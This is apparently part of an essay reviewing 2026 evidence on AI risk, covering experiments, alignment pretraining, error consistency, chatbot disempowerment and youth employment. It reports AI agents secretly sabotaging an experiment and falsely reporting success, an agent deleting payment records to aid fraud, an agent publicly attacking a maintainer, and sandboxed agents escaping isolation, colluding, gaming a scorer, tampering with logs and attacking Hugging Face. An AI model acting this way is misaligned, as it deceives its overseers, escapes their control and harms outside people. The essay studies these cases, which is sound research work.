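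Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it made the procedure do nothing, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Most of the models sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs.

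This is evidence that some AI systems will override the people in charge and hide it. It is weaker evidence of power-seeking, because the agent was trying to stop one experiment that it considered wrong. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. A model that never interfered in 20 runs could still interfere up to about 16 per cent of the time, based on their 95 per cent interval.

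In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. The review's doubts about situational awareness therefore seem somewhat dated, although a model can recognise the style of a test without knowing much about itself. Gemini's suspicion also makes the sabotage harder to interpret. It was only slightly more likely to interfere secretly when it mentioned a test, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

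Lynch and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which an agent harmed people by obeying its user. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company mislead his investors and, at his request, deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to him. In other runs of the same scenario, it warned the investors even though the founder didn't want it to. Training it to obey more reliably would prevent the warnings but might make the fraud easier.

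At least one similar case has occurred outside a simulation. A volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

### Do stories about AI make AI worse?

Sornette and colleagues suggested that models coerce people because their training text is full of coercion. Kutasov and colleagues gave a related explanation for blackmail. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat, so Kutasov and colleagues think that a model working as an agent fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about hostile machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

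A direct test is to change the text and train the model again. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a small language model that differed only in their training text about AI. For one version, the researchers generated documents about AI systems behaving badly and added them to the ordinary training text. For another, they added generated documents about AI systems behaving well. In each case, the added documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. For a third version, they removed most discussion of AI.

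The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. One action in each scenario was misaligned and would help with many different goals, for instance by letting the AI avoid shutdown. The added documents described situations like those in some of the scenarios, and the researchers used the remaining scenarios to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

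| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects how a model answers such questions. But choosing the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time doesn't show a preference for misbehaving, because a model that guessed at random would choose it half the time. The added stories about bad AI also made no difference on the held-out questions. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger, since their effect carried over almost completely to those questions.

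All four models then received the same additional training in conversation and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about aligned AI. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, although bad examples added late in training could have a lasting effect.

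These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, and the researchers asked them to choose between two sentences rather than carry out a plan. The researchers also left out the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning models. Within those limits, the study is evidence against the assumption, made in some arguments about power-seeking, that an AI's goals are a random draw. Developers can shift the distribution considerably with 1 per cent of the training text. The study does not show whether this would still work when a system gained a great deal by misbehaving.

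### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Models of agentic conflict usually assume that a misaligned system pursues the same goal over a long period. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail in this consistent way or are just erratic. They gave each system the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

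Bias is how far a system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 100. One system answers 90 every time, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first system's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

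Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but even on the same task, a model's longer attempts were more inconsistent than its shorter ones.

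Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or more inconsistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks got larger, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path to it.

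If future systems behave like this, takeover becomes less likely. Takeover would require a system to carry out thousands of steps over months without losing track of its aim, and these results suggest that systems are least consistent on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues expect something closer to industrial accidents, in which a system does serious damage without pursuing a stable goal. That would weaken the case for agentic conflict, but not necessarily for systemic failure, since erratic systems can also bring down an economy that depends on them.

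Incoherence is the proportion of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If bias falls from 60 to 3 and variance from 40 to 7, total error falls by 90 per cent, but incoherence rises from 40 to 70 per cent. The measure also compares results rather than aims, so a system that tried to cheat on every attempt, in a different way each time, could look inconsistent even though its aim never changed.

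Inconsistency can also be corrected. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is often impractical for real-world actions, which can't be taken back and averaged. But several agents could check each other's plans before any of them acts.

Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect consistent error to dominate as systems become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing, because a better system will pursue the faulty objective more accurately. They conclude that research on reward hacking has become relatively more important. A few months after they published, a large group of AI agents put great effort into satisfying a scoring system.

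### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. The agents were in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate software from other systems. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university, gives these figures and reports traffic of more than 70,000 messages and files.

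The figures come from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

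OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But according to METR's August report, the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. This makes sense if they could already cheat and still needed to avoid being caught.

Much of this fits agentic conflict. The agents pursued an outcome that their developers did not want, kept at it for days, and harmed an outside company. They also overcame the isolation meant to prevent them from working together. At least one agent recognised what was happening. In an excerpt in the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation*, it called another agent's conduct malicious and decided not to take part. The others had access to similar knowledge about right and wrong, so ignorance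 is not a good explanation for the conduct of all 700.

Goldstein thought AI systems might learn to act together, and in this incident hundreds of agents did so without anyone's help. Hägele and colleagues found that single systems become less consistent over long tasks, but this group kept up a joint effort for several days. The agents may have corrected each other's mistakes, as averaging corrected o4-mini's, though we can't infer from one incident how often such efforts fail.

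However, the agents' aim appears to have been narrow. According to METR's interpretation, they broke into another company's systems to get a good result in a test, which is specification gaming. The break-in resembles the pursuit of an instrumental goal, but nothing in METR's account of the motive suggests that the agents wanted lasting power or meant to resist people after the test.

Other facts fit a failure of testing and isolation. OpenAI had given the agents a task that called for hacking and a scorer they could try to deceive. The sandboxes did not keep the agents apart, and the evaluation continued while they exchanged tens of thousands of messages. According to OpenAI, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. With closer monitoring, OpenAI could have stopped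 the agents much earlier, whatever their goals were.

A more careful engineer might well have prevented this attack, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test its cause may not have been structural. But Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. One careful engineer would not have prevented them all. The companies may be under similar pressure to run demanding tests quickly, or their training methods may produce similar goals in their agents. We can't tell which from the number of incidents, and neither METR's account nor OpenAI's establishes that competition caused the lapses at OpenAI.

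METR wants companies to investigate what motives drove the agents in the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. This treats the two readings as parts of one explanation, which seems right here. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they wanted to deceive the scorer, and they were able to do it because their sandbox was not secure.

How much outsiders can learn also depends on the company. Greenblatt and two METR employees worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to beSpacific's 2026 reprint of the report's opening. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A LessWrong commenter still criticised OpenAI's terms as very restrictive and asked for the kind of access and independence that US plane crash investigators have.

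The incident shows that a company can take days to discover what its own systems have done. But people did notice the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents, so the incident doesn't support the claim that such failures are already beyond correction.

### Disempowerment in ordinary chatbot use

For systemic models, the closest thing to a large direct measurement is a study of individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this situational disempowerment.

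An AI model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When compared with human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level. That is fairly good agreement, but one level can be the difference between a moderate case and a severe one.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, the assistant agreed with users who believed there were elaborate plots against them. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

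Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards, but they also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. In another 0.018 per cent, or about 270, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something don't always tell the chatbot.

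Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at this low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rate may be different for other chatbots, since the sample came from one company's product and people use other chatbots for different things.

The most relevant finding for systemic models is that, in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Developers often train models on this kind of short-term approval, so a company could make its assistant worse for people by giving them what they seem to want. This is close to Christiano's worry about systems that pursue what is easy to measure. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found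 that it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer the higher score.

Among rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The models had changed, but the kinds of people who chose to leave ratings, or how much they trusted AI, may also have changed.

This is still far from a collective loss of control. Someone who asks a chatbot to write every message to their partner can still vote, strike and refuse an order. A person could also have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while their government no longer needed to listen to them. Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. They suggest, but did not test, that the two could connect if people working with AI produced work that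 didn't reflect their values but still outcompeted everyone else's.

### Jobs

Employment data bear more directly on gradual disempowerment. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) did not find that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

The gap is large for the people it affects but small compared with the whole workforce. If these young workers would otherwise have held 2 per cent of all jobs, for example, a 19 per cent shortfall would be about 0.4 per cent of all jobs. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on a change big enough that companies and governments could manage without most people's work. A sustained fall in the share of income that goes to workers, or in the share of tax that comes from them, would be much stronger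 evidence than a gap in one age group.

The gap could still matter because senior staff learn to judge difficult cases by starting with easier ones. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI can do the easy work, they may find in ten or fifteen years that few people can check what the AI does. This loss of expertise, which Sahoo worried about in public bodies, could begin long before unemployment rises.
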